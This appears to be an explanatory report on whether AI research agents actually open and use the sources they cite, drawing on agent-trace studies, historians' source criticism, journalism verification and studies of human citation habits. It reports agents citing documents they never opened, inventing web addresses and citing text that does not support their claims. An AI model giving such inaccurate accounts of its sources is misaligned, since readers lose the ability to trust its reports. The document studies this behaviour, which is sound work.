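# Do AI research agents read the primary sources their conclusions depend on?

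## What happens when a research agent reads a source?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web or a document library, opens some of what it finds and writes a report with citations, usually over many steps. AI companies sell such agents under the name "deep research". A link in one of these reports shows only that the agent named the page. Readers may naturally assume that the agent also opened the page and found the claim there, because the reports resemble the work of a careful human researcher. Different kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether the agent opened the page, how much of its text the agent received and whether that text affected the sentence.

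### From question to report

A language model writes one token (a fragment of about four characters) at a time. The facts it writes can come from its training, which adjusted the model's internal numbers to predict a vast amount of text. They can also come from its context window, the text available to the model as it writes: the user's question, the developer's instructions and whatever the search tools have returned so far.

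The model writes a search query based on the question, a search engine runs it, and a list of results enters the model's context window. In *OpenResearcher* (2026), an open-source agent, each result consists of a title, a web address and a summary. A *snippet* is the short extract of a page that appears in such a list. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett recorded runs of OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and found a median snippet length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

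The model then searches again, opens a result or starts to write. In the system that *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes, a model chooses which pages to visit from only their titles and snippets, so it can miss a good paper because the title is dull. To open a page, the model calls a tool that fetches it, but the tool may show only part of the page at a time. The tool in *OpenResearcher*, for example, can jump to one place in a page and display a set number of lines.

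The length of sources explains much of this. Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper at about 125,000. OpenAI limits the context window for its web search tool to 128,000 tokens, so a single paper of that length would nearly fill it. Developers therefore cut long pages off at a limit, or let the model write code that filters a page before the text enters the context window. Some systems keep notes instead of pages, such as the one in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, which stores a few extracted passages and a short summary for each page it rates as useful.

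At the end, the model drafts the report and attaches citations. Under the agent instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, each search snippet carries an identifier, and the model wraps each claim in a marker that lists the identifiers of its sources. The agent can therefore cite a page it has never opened without breaking these instructions.

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's searches, page openings, tool results and messages. For its deep research models, OpenAI returns a list of the tool calls made while producing the answer and labels each web call as a search, a page opening or a search within a page. Much of what we know about how research agents read sources comes from records like these.

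Sometimes the trace is empty because the model answered from training. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly from stable knowledge such as established facts. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled systems gave in the spring of 2025, and found no logged page visit behind 15.6 percent of them. Those models are long out of date, and the logs may have been incomplete. Training can also supply single sentences in a report otherwise full of sources. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, labels a claim "LLM memory" when it generated it without a relevant passage. Few readers of other systems' reports get such a label. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026)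 found "LLM memory" claims in a first round of Asta's reports and almost none in a second.

### Primary and secondary sources

A *primary source* is the document closest to the fact in question, such as the study, the ruling, the dataset or the eyewitness record. A *secondary source* reports, summarises or interprets a primary one. The same document can be either, depending on the question. A newspaper article about a clinical trial is a secondary source on whether the drug worked, because a journalist wrote it from the paper or a press release, but it is a primary source on how the press covered the trial. Sorting a list of links into primary and secondary sources therefore requires knowing which claim each link is meant to support.

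### Six states of a document

Between the search and the finished report, a document can be in any of six states.

| State | Meaning | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The document appeared in search results shown to the agent | The list of results in the trace |
| Opened | The agent made a call to fetch the document or search inside it, whether or not useful text came back | The call in the trace |
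| Delivered | Some of its text entered the context of the model that wrote the claim | The text that this model received |
| Used | Its text influenced what the model wrote | A comparison with what the model writes without that text |
| Cited | The report names the document as the source of a claim | The report |
| Supporting | The document backs the claim attached to it | The document itself |

"Delivered" means delivered to the model that wrote the claim. Some systems divide the work among several agents, so a page that one agent fetched may never reach the one that writes. Researchers measure the last row most often. *Citation support* means a checker who reads the cited document finds that it backs the claim. The checker can be a person, but reports contain too many claims for that to be practical, so most studies use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades another model's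 output.

Judges make mistakes, and some make many more than others. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had people sort 50 sentences from one system's reports into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "no issues". Their judge chose the same category 76 percent of the time. Singha Roy and colleagues set a harder task, scoring from 1 to 5 how far a claim overstates its evidence. Two human annotators gave the same score to 58 percent of 73 claims. GPT-5 matched the first annotator on 56 percent, about as often as the second annotator did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched on only 19 percent.

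In practice, almost any of the six states can occur without the ones next to it, so reaching one state does not necessarily imply the earlier ones.

Research agents often cite documents they have not opened. On one set of research questions, Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited. A search snippet may still contain the sentence that supports the claim. Anthropic's tools return search results in encrypted form, so an outsider cannot see how much text, if any, the model received from pages it never opened. Some cited documents never appeared in search results because they do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a 10.7 percent rate of invented web addresses for two deep research agents, one of them built on the now superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro.

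An agent can also open a document and get nothing. When Anthropic's fetch tool fails to retrieve a page, it still returns the web's standard code for success, with the error message inside, so a script that checks only the code would count the page as read. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents that had to find one particular scientific paper in a fixed collection. In one version of the test, the agents made 5,198 calls to search inside papers, of which 30 ended in an error and three found no matching text. Failures are probably more common on the open web because of paywalls and broken links, but a failed call is at least easy to spot in a full trace.

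Text that reaches an agent may have no effect on what it does. The best numbers on this come from a related problem, how coding agents use notes kept from earlier work. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracked such notes through 8,000 recorded runs with three memory systems. Most of the delivered notes were irrelevant to the task, and in each system the agents left between 51 and 80 percent of the relevant ones unused. Agents may well be more likely to use web pages they chose to open than notes that a memory system inserted unasked.

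A document can influence a report without being cited in it. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In an "uncited output", the agent's material supports a sentence and includes a citation, but the agent omits the citation. In "uncited input reliance", the sentence depends on notes that had no citation by the time they reached the agent. Their test shows that the material supports the sentence, which is slightly weaker than showing that the sentence came from it. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in Perplexity's Sonar models, which logged a median of ten pages per answer and cited a median of five. This evidence is weaker because the study had to assume that every logged page was relevant.

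Finally, an agent can receive a document's text, cite it and reach the right answer even though the text doesn't support that answer. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, a claim about how reactive oxygen species activate a protein called FoxO3a when neurons die. They ran it with two slightly different sets of search scores. In one run the model cited a sentence about oxygen species and autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts, and in the other it cited a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim. The tools had checked that the model received the text of both, and both runs returned the verdict the benchmark counts as correct.

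### One claim, three documents

An invented example shows how the states look in a trace. Suppose a trial gives a new heart drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. In the placebo group, 200 patients die or enter hospital, compared with 140 in the drug group, which is 30 percent fewer. Deaths alone barely differ, with 50 in the placebo group and 48 in the drug group. The full paper gives all of these numbers, but the abstract gives only the combined result. A newspaper reports the trial under the headline "Heart pill cuts deaths by 30 percent".

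A user asks an agent whether the drug saves lives. The agent's search returns the news story, the journal's abstract page and a PDF of the full paper, each with a snippet. The trace shows that the agent opened the news story and received its text, then tried to open the PDF and received an error. The agent writes that the drug "cut deaths by 30 percent" and cites the paper.

| | News story | Abstract page | Full paper |
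|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delivered | Whole text | Snippet only | Snippet only |
| Used | Very likely | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Cited | No | No | Yes |
| Supporting | Yes | No | No |

The news story supports the claim, but the claim is false, so support doesn't guarantee truth. The trace shows only that the agent very likely used the story, since the phrase about deaths appears there and nowhere else in the context window. To be sure, one would have to remove the story and run the agent again.

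The agent could instead take the combined result from the abstract's snippet, write that the drug "cut deaths and hospital admissions, taken together, by 30 percent", and again cite the full paper. An LLM judge checking this sentence against the paper would correctly pass it. But the agent still has not seen the paper's results, and does not know that deaths, which the user asked about, hardly changed.

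In a third version, the agent opens the PDF, reads the table of deaths, and reports 50 against 48, citing the paper. The paper supports the claim, but the claim may still have come from elsewhere. If the model had seen the trial in training, it might have written the same sentence without the paper's text.

### What "read" means

This report uses "read" in two senses. The first covers events that a trace can record, such as a call and the text it returned. The second is causal dependence, meaning that the claim would have been different without the text. Both senses leave open whether a language model understands anything. These definitions are partly a necessity because, as *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) points out in a study of more than 14 million search requests, logs don't directly show what an agent attended to in a document. The study instead measured how many of the new words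 in an agent's next query had already appeared in earlier results, without assuming that the agent had taken them from there.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for how agents use sources. Li and Zhao use "exposure" to mean that a paper's identifier appeared in a list of results. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) does not count a match on the title alone as exposure to the source text, and Xu and colleagues use "exposed text" for the part that reached the model's input. Yi and colleagues call a group of runs "exposed" if the runs touched the values that the experiment had altered. The meaning of "faithfulness" varies too. Hirsch and colleagues use it for a sentence that the agent's own inputs support, whereas Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim faithful if it is no stronger or broader than the evidence in the cited documents. Even ordinary words are used loosely. OpenAI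 describes all the addresses that a search retrieved as "consulted", and Strauss and colleagues use "read" for any relevant site in the search log.

From here on, we use "listed" and "delivered" in place of the various kinds of exposure. "Citation support" means only that the cited document backs the claim, and "citation faithfulness" means that the document also helped produce the claim.

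## Why do historians and journalists go back to the original?

A claim can change each time someone repeats it, and the person repeating it may not know where it came from. Historians and journalists developed rules to deal with this problem. The rules describe what a careful person does before relying on a document, so we can also use them to judge research agents.

### What historians ask of a document

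Historians call this work source criticism. Much of it comes from philologists, who study the language of old texts and how those texts were passed down. They had methods for deciding whether a medieval poem was genuine, who had written it and which surviving version was the most reliable. According to *In Defence of History*, the German historian Leopold von Ranke brought these methods into the study of modern history.

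By the end of the nineteenth century, handbooks had turned these methods into a system with two parts. In *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, Bernheim (1903) uses external criticism to decide whether a source can be admitted as historical evidence, and internal criticism to establish whether the events really happened. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), in *Introduction to the study of history*, divide the work a little differently. They use external criticism to determine where a document comes from and whether its text has survived intact, and internal criticism to determine what the author meant, whether he believed it and whether he was in a position to know it.

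Historians go back to the original because they can't observe the past. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from a laboratory assistant's reports. Somebody saw an event, remembered it and wrote it down, and the account may then have been copied. A mistake at any of these steps can ruin the historian's conclusion.

The most obvious job of external criticism is to catch forgeries. A forger named Vrain-Lucas offered the French scholar Michel Chasles letters signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine. A more common problem is a genuine document with borrowed contents. If a book published in Paris in 1890 silently copies one from 1850, the 1850 author is responsible for the copied parts. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages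 are worthless as evidence about the ninth century. Students still learn to check for borrowing. In *Handreichung zur Quellenkritik und Quelleninterpretation*, a handout for history students at Mannheim, Löhr tells them to ask what an author relies on and whether he is reporting what third parties said.

In internal criticism, the historian then asks how the author could have known. Even a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him, so Langlois and Seignobos call his account largely second-hand. They want the historian to trace a statement back through each intermediary to the person who first made it, and then ask whether that person observed accurately. This is often impossible because the documents are lost. But if an author can have had no information about a fact, his statement about it has no value as evidence. Langlois and Seignobos also complain about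 reporters who published accounts of meetings they had not attended, and suspect that such accounts are often written from the programme.

To find out what an author meant, a historian has to read the whole text before using a phrase from it, which Langlois and Seignobos call the rule of context. Words change meaning between periods and authors. The Latin *vel* means "or" in classical texts and "and" in some medieval ones, so a reader who knows only classical Latin could misread a line in a medieval document. Langlois and Seignobos also warn that someone who reads only to extract information will notice the phrases that fit his own ideas and assemble an imaginary text from them. The same danger presumably applies to any person or program that searches a long document for a keyword and reads only the lines around each match.

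The handbook acknowledges that a complete check of every word and step would take more time than anybody has, and that even the most exacting historians use a shortened version.

### When several witnesses count as one

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. The historians Langlois and Seignobos say that a hundred authors who reproduce one observation still amount to one observation, just as a hundred printed copies of a book are not a hundred documents. They had newspapers in mind too, since several papers would sometimes publish the same correspondence, or several reporters would let one of them do the work for all.

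To find out who copied whom, historians borrowed a technique that philologists use on manuscripts. Suppose that 20 manuscripts of a text survive, and that 18 have one wording of a line and two have another. If 17 of the 18 were copied from the eighteenth, they add no evidence for the first wording, even though it is in the majority. Philologists detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Accurate copies of a correct text will all match, so correct passages reveal little about who copied from whom. But if several manuscripts have the same mistakes in the same places, they very probably descend from one manuscript that contained them.

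Suppose, for example, that four web pages describe the result of the hypothetical heart drug trial from the previous section. All four say that 200 patients in the placebo group died or entered hospital, that 30 percent fewer did in the drug group, and that the drug was invented five years ago. They differ on two details.

| | Drug patients who died or entered hospital | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
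| Page A | 140 | 3 years |
| Page B | 104 | 3 years |
| Page C | 104 | 8 years |
| Page D | 104 | 8 years |

Three of the four pages, B, C and D, give the figure as 104. But 30 percent fewer than 200 is 140, so someone must have swapped two digits. Three writers are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so the three pages probably go back to one text. C and D also both say the trial lasted eight years, which is impossible because the drug is only five years old. One of them probably copied the other, or both copied a page that already had the two mistakes. B is unlikely to have copied C or D, because its author would have had to correct the trial length without correcting the figure.

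So each patient count has only one independent source, and arithmetic shows which count is right. All four pages, including page A, which has no mistakes, together provide only one trial's worth of evidence on whether the drug works. A reader who can open the paper doesn't need to work out which page copied which. Philologists compare copies because the original has usually disappeared. Langlois and Seignobos say that when the author's own manuscript survives, the only thing to do is reproduce it faithfully.

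An easy mistake is weaker evidence of copying than a strange one, because people can make it independently. For example, two journalists could each read an abstract about "deaths and hospital admissions" and write only "deaths". Langlois and Seignobos call it "inconceivable" that several copyists would independently make exactly the same errors, but this seems too strong, since their own handbook lists slips that scribes made in every country and every age. Shared wording is also a clue, but Bernheim makes an exception for set phrases, which people repeat without having read one another.

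Witnesses can also depend on one another without copying. They may share an interest or a prejudice, or one author may repeat a single observation in two documents. Langlois and Seignobos therefore say that a historian may not treat agreement between two statements as confirmation until he has shown that they are independent. They add that a perfect match should make him suspicious, because two people who really saw the same event will describe it differently. The most convincing agreement is therefore on a few points between accounts that otherwise differ.

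### How experts read

Wineburg (1991), in *Historical Problem Solving*, studied what historians do in practice rather than what handbooks recommend. Eight historians and eight high school seniors thought aloud while they evaluated documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. Three habits distinguished the historians. They looked at who had written a document, and when and why, before they read it (sourcing), compared documents with one another (corroboration), and placed each one in the circumstances of its time and place (contextualization).

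The participants also ranked by trustworthiness eight texts, including eyewitness accounts, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. Wineburg reports in *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991) that the historians put the textbook last, below the novel. According to the textbook, the American militiamen "stood their ground" before the British fired, but neither the British nor the American eyewitness accounts describe it that way. One student with perfect grades put the textbook first because it was "just reporting the facts", and another student called it "straight information".

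The students had well above average test scores, and they could summarise the documents and answer questions about them. The historians' advantage did not come only from knowing more about the period. One of them, a medievalist, could answer only a third of the questions in a short quiz on the American Revolution, yet he analysed a letter from 1775 in much the same way as the specialists did. Each group had eight people, and the groups differed in age and education, so the study can't show exactly what produced the habits. It does suggest that a person can understand a text well and still misjudge its value as evidence.

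The historians in that study received their documents from a researcher. On the open web, readers first have to work out what they are looking at, and historians did this much less well than they read documents they were given. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and most of the students preferred the splinter group's site.

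The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely, including its layout, logo and references. The fact-checkers glanced at it, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It was faster and more accurate. The fact-checkers also spent longer on search results before clicking, using the snippets to decide which page to open.

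Lateral reading, in which the reader leaves a document to consult secondary sources about it, complements going back to the original. Close reading establishes what a document contains, but a reader needs outside information to judge whether its author deserves belief. The old handbooks also recommended looking for this information. Langlois and Seignobos, for example, tell historians to supplement their analysis of a document with whatever other documents reveal about its author. Historians had to visit archives to do this, but fact-checkers can now do it online.

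### Verification in journalism

Journalists have less time than historians, but their witnesses are usually still alive. In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Kovach and Rosenstiel argue that a "discipline of verification" separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda and fiction. They ask reporters never to add anything that was not there, never to deceive the audience, to be as open as possible about their methods, to rely on their own original reporting and to be humble about what they know. Original reporting is the journalist's version of going back to the source. A newspaper that repeats another newspaper's story also repeats any errors in it, and gives readers the impression that two newsrooms found the same thing.

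A reporter traces a figure from the news story to the press release, then to the study, and then to the table. At each step, she checks what was counted, for which group and over what period, because writers often drop these details when they shorten a text. In the heart drug example, the words "and hospital admissions" disappeared somewhere between the abstract and the headline. To trace a quotation, she looks for the recording, the transcript or someone who was in the room. Famous quotations often fail this test. Langlois and Seignobos note that historians know what Martin Luther told the Diet of Worms in 1521 because enough people who heard him wrote it down, and that he did not say the words traditionally attributed to him (presumably "Here I stand, I can do no other").

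Some magazines go further and have a second person check the whole article. At *The New Yorker*, the writer hands over notes, recordings, documents and telephone numbers. A fact-checker goes through the text line by line, marks everything that could be wrong, including names, dates and descriptions, and looks for a source for each item. She calls the people in the article, including those it doesn't quote. Earlier newspaper stories can point her to a source, but they are poor proof by themselves because they may contain the same mistake.

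A magazine fact-checker applies a stricter test than citation support, because she checks whether a sentence is true and will reject it if the cited page is wrong. She also sees the writer's notes, so she can often tell where a claim came from as well as whether a source supports it.

### When a secondary source is better

A primary source is not always the best one to use, because some questions need more evidence than any single primary source contains. The heart drug trial recorded only about 50 deaths in each group, so the gap between the groups would typically vary by about ten through chance alone. If the drug really prevents one death in ten, the trial should find about five fewer deaths in the drug group, which is too few to distinguish from chance. A review that pools 20 trials of the same size would expect about 1,000 deaths against 900, with random variation of around 44, and would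 have a fair chance of detecting the effect. For someone asking whether the drug saves lives, a good review is therefore more useful than the original paper, however carefully they read the paper.

Specialists also see things in a document that other readers miss. One historian in Wineburg's study was reading the 1775 letter from the president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress to Benjamin Franklin in London. It mentions that Massachusetts was refusing to submit along "with her sister colonies". The historian recognised this as an appeal to the other colonies to stay united, although the letter was meant for circulation in Parliament and contains nothing about disunity. He knew to look for it because he had read a book by another historian, Jack Rakove, about how hard it was to hold the colonies together. Rakove's book and the textbook that the historians distrusted are both secondary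 sources, so a reader can learn little about a source's value just from knowing that it is secondary.

Being close to an event does not make a witness honest either. The letter was written to persuade. Langlois and Seignobos point out that the strict rules that make official records look trustworthy also encourage small lies. When the proceedings did not fit the required form, clerks would change the date or the list of people present. Confessions can mislead too. Charles IX of France boasted that he had organised the massacre of St Bartholomew's Day, but according to the handbook he had not. Memoirs written decades later deserve the same caution as second-hand reports, even though the writers were there. An older copy of a text is also not necessarily better than a newer one, since a careful sixteenth-century scribe may have worked from an excellent manuscript that has since disappeared.

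General knowledge can outweigh even a large number of primary sources. In the handbook's most extreme example, thousands of people left testimony that they had seen the devil, while no eyewitness account survives of Pisistratus, the ruler of ancient Athens. Historians still accept that Pisistratus existed and reject the devil, because the devil's existence would contradict everything the established sciences have found.

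These are good reasons to use secondary sources, and to read them first on an unfamiliar subject, but they don't justify citing a primary source that one knows only through a secondary one. A review can misreport a trial, and a reader who sees the trial in the footnote will assume that the writer checked it. A writer who relied on the review should name it. Scholars can do this by writing "quoted in" or "cited in", which is standard practice, although they don't always do so.

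### What this means for an agent

Five of these requirements leave evidence that an outsider can check without deciding whether a language model understands what it reads.

| Requirement | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Identify the origin | The agent followed the claim back to the study, ruling, dataset or speaker behind it |
| Open it | The trace contains a call that fetched this document and returned its text |
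| Read the relevant part in context | The model that wrote the claim received the passage, along with any definitions and qualifications that affect its meaning |
| Test independence | The agent found out where agreeing sources got the claim before counting them as separate confirmation |
| State what it did not see | The report tells the reader when a claim rests on a snippet, an abstract or someone else's summary |

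How much an agent should read to understand a passage in context depends on the source. Few human researchers read every page of everything they cite, although Langlois and Seignobos wanted historians to read the entire text first. To use a number from a clinical trial, an agent would usually need only the table, its notes and the definition of what the researchers counted. To cite a sentence from a court ruling, it would need to know whether the sentence comes from the majority opinion or a dissent.

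An agent also can't trace every claim in a long report to its origin, and tracing most of them would be of little use. It should focus on *load-bearing claims*, which would change the report's conclusion if they were wrong. In a report on whether the heart drug saves lives, the number of deaths is load-bearing, unlike the year the company was founded.

The last requirement takes almost no effort, and an agent can meet it even when it has not met the others. If the PDF of the heart drug paper does not open, the agent can still write that, according to the abstract, the drug reduced deaths and hospital admissions taken together, and that it could not open the full paper to check deaths alone.

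## How often do people cite works they have not read?

Scholars and reporters often break the rules described above, so it would be unfair to judge research agents only against those rules. Most of the evidence on what people read before they cite is indirect, because nobody can watch thousands of scholars work.

### What misprints reveal

The best-known estimate comes from *Read before you cite!* (2003), in which the electrical engineers Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that only about 20 percent of the people who cite a paper have read it. They inferred copying from shared mistakes, as philologists do with manuscripts. Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times.

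Simkin and Roychowdhury first argued that so many people were unlikely to have made the same slip independently, because a four-digit page number with one wrong digit can go wrong in 10,000 ways. The correct number is 36, since each of the four digits has nine wrong values. Their follow-up paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, used a more sensible figure of about 50 likely misprints per reference. If all 50 were equally likely, each would appear about four times among 196 misprints, so copying is still by far the best explanation for the one that appeared 78 times.

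The simplest version of their calculation counts the 45 people who introduced a misprint as readers and the 151 who repeated one as copiers. The share of readers, R, is then 45/196, or about 23 percent. This is an upper bound, since some of the 45 may have made the error while copying from another paper's reference list.

To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citing paper, including any misprint. Either way, the author introduces a new misprint with probability M, which is 45/4,300, or about 1 percent. Let *t* be the share of all citations that contain a misprint, here about 4.6 percent. If *t* has settled at a stable level, a new citation is as likely to contain a misprint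 as the existing ones:

*t* = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)*t*

New misprints account for only about 1 of the 4.6 percentage points, so copied ones must account for the rest. That requires about 78 percent of authors to copy, which makes R about 22 percent. But the misprint rate *t* had probably not reached a steady level, because the earliest citations were presumably correct and misprints take time to spread. Producing 196 misprints from an error-free start takes more copying, and correcting for this lowers R to 17 percent.

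The follow-up paper covers twelve well-known papers. The simple ratio of distinct misprints to total misprints ranged from 12 to 58 percent, and the median estimate of R, assuming it was the same for all twelve, was 18 percent. The method works only for famous papers, because citations of other papers contain too few misprints. Authors are more likely to find an obscure paper directly than through someone else's reference list, so Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that R is about a third for the literature at large.

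Someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, typing a reference from the original took no more effort than copying it from elsewhere. They add that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. The first reply seems weak, since someone who read a paper a year ago may well copy its page numbers from whatever source is at hand. In the follow-up, they concede that copying doesn't prove non-reading. They also report that 39 of the repeated misprints came from papers that shared an author with an earlier one, and people who reuse their own reference lists may have read the paper the first time. Leaving these out raises the upper bound from 23 to 29 percent. When they checked 88 of the misprints against the citing articles, 16 turned out to be errors in the citation database.

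The estimate could also be too high, because it counts as a "reader" anyone who took the reference from a trusted source. That includes a good database, so someone who never saw the paper can be counted. The misprints are strong evidence that most authors who cite a famous paper copy the reference, but they don't reliably show how many have read it.

Copied wording is better evidence that a source went unread than copied page numbers are. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who traced how a passage by the Spanish philosopher Ortega was quoted. The sociologists Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted it. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. The wording in those six papers almost certainly did not come from Ortega's book.

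### What researchers admit

*Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers whether they had copied citations from other works to give the impression that they had consulted the sources themselves. Of the 7,154 who answered, 20.7 percent said they had done so in the previous three years, most of them more than once. About a quarter of the researchers who received the questionnaire completed it, and some of them may have been reluctant to admit the practice. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) surveyed 1,573 researchers in Portugal about twelve questionable practices. Citing papers without consulting the primary source was among the three they admitted to most often.

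The reported rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands and found that 0.6 percent reported frequent "improper referencing of sources". That is far below the Norwegian total but equals the share of Norwegians who had copied citations in this way "several times" rather than once or a few times.

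### Quotation errors in medicine

Other researchers look up the cited source and check whether it backs the claim. In this literature, a "quotation" is any claim that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references had a quotation error. The latest update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations and puts the error rate at 16.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0).

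About half of the errors, or 8.0 percent of all quotations, were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the disorder. Minor errors leave the main point standing, as when an author wrote "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding from an original paper. These *secondary quotations* made up 5.3 percent in the studies that reported them.

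The rate is lower than in 2015 because the denominator changed, not because authors have become more careful. In the studies that counted, articles used each reference 1.56 times on average. If an article uses 100 references a total of 156 times and makes 26 errors, its error rate is 26 percent of references but 17 percent of quotations, which count each use separately. Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 result by quotations and got 17.0 percent. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and got 14.5 percent.

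Error rates vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent, partly because judging minor errors is subjective. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the 46 studies. Those 22 had lower error rates than the rest, so the true average may be higher than 16.9 percent.

None of these errors proves that the author had not read the source. People misread papers, and references can end up beside the wrong sentence when an author revises a manuscript. Conversely, an author who has not read the source but copies an accurate claim about it from another paper makes no error that a checker would find.

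### The Porter and Jick letter

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and considered only one of the four major. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction. They named the drugs involved in these cases but did not report the doses, the length of treatment, or what happened to the patients after they went home.

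Many doctors later cited the letter in discussions of long-term treatment for chronic pain. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of it up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time. Two reviewers assessed each of the 608 citations. In 439 of the articles (72.2 percent), the authors cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 (80.8 percent), they did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital.

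Some authors claimed much more than the letter did. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints examples from the appendix to the 2017 analysis. In 1998, one group wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In a 1994 article, the authors assumed that the letter was about cancer pain, which it does not mention.

The 72 percent figure is not a misquotation rate, because Porter and Jick did conclude that addiction was rare among their patients. Failing to mention that the patients were hospitalized is better evidence that an author hadn't read the letter. The word "hospitalized" is in the letter's first sentence but not in its title, so authors who knew only the title or someone else's summary would be expected to leave it out. Until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, reading the letter also meant finding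 a printed copy. But someone could read all five sentences and still not mention the hospital, so the counts can't show how many authors had skipped the letter.

Even people writing about the letter's misuse have misreported its contents. A Rutgers page, *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin*, wrongly gives it four sentences and two cases of addiction. The *Los Angeles Times* printed 11,822 patients instead of 11,882, and California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course* of the epidemic reproduced the passage with the wrong number. *The opioid epidemic*, a 2017 scientific review, states that only four patients had well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", which is not in the letter.

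Leung and colleagues believe this pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. That is plausible, and *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* lists the letter among the articles the industry used to argue that opioids prescribed for pain are "rarely" addictive. But citation counts alone can't show how many prescriptions the letter influenced.

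### How reporters check facts

Shapiro, Brin and colleagues (2013), in *Verification as a Strategic Ritual*, interviewed 28 Canadian newspaper journalists about how they had checked one of their own stories. Half had recently won an award for their work, and the researchers chose the other half semi-randomly. Hong (2013) reports that the journalists took great care over spelling names and regularly checked street addresses and distances. They usually did not cross-check background information, people's accounts of their own lives or reconstructed conversations unless the claim was extremely controversial or could be libellous. They often relied on one person's word.

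The journalists therefore put much of their effort into checking small facts that are easy to verify and embarrassing to get wrong. According to Poynter (2013), an American journalism institute, the researchers concluded that journalists checked "a larger but greyer assertion" less. A claim that a conclusion depends on may well be of this second kind. The journalists considered primary documents the most reliable sources, especially for court cases and scientific studies. They also thought quotations had to be exactly right, but some transcribed recorded interviews while others rarely used a recorder.

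The researchers could not check these accounts, so actual practice may be looser. Shapiro thinks reporters lack the methodical discipline that *The Elements of Journalism* describes. Rosenstiel, who co-wrote the book, replied that it calls for journalists to become more rigorous and does not claim that they already are.

Numbers may get less scrutiny than they deserve. *How Daily Journalists Verify Numbers and Statistics in News Stories* (Van Witsen, 2020) cites earlier research in which many journalists treated any numerical claim as unarguable truth.

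### Which numbers can be compared with an agent's?

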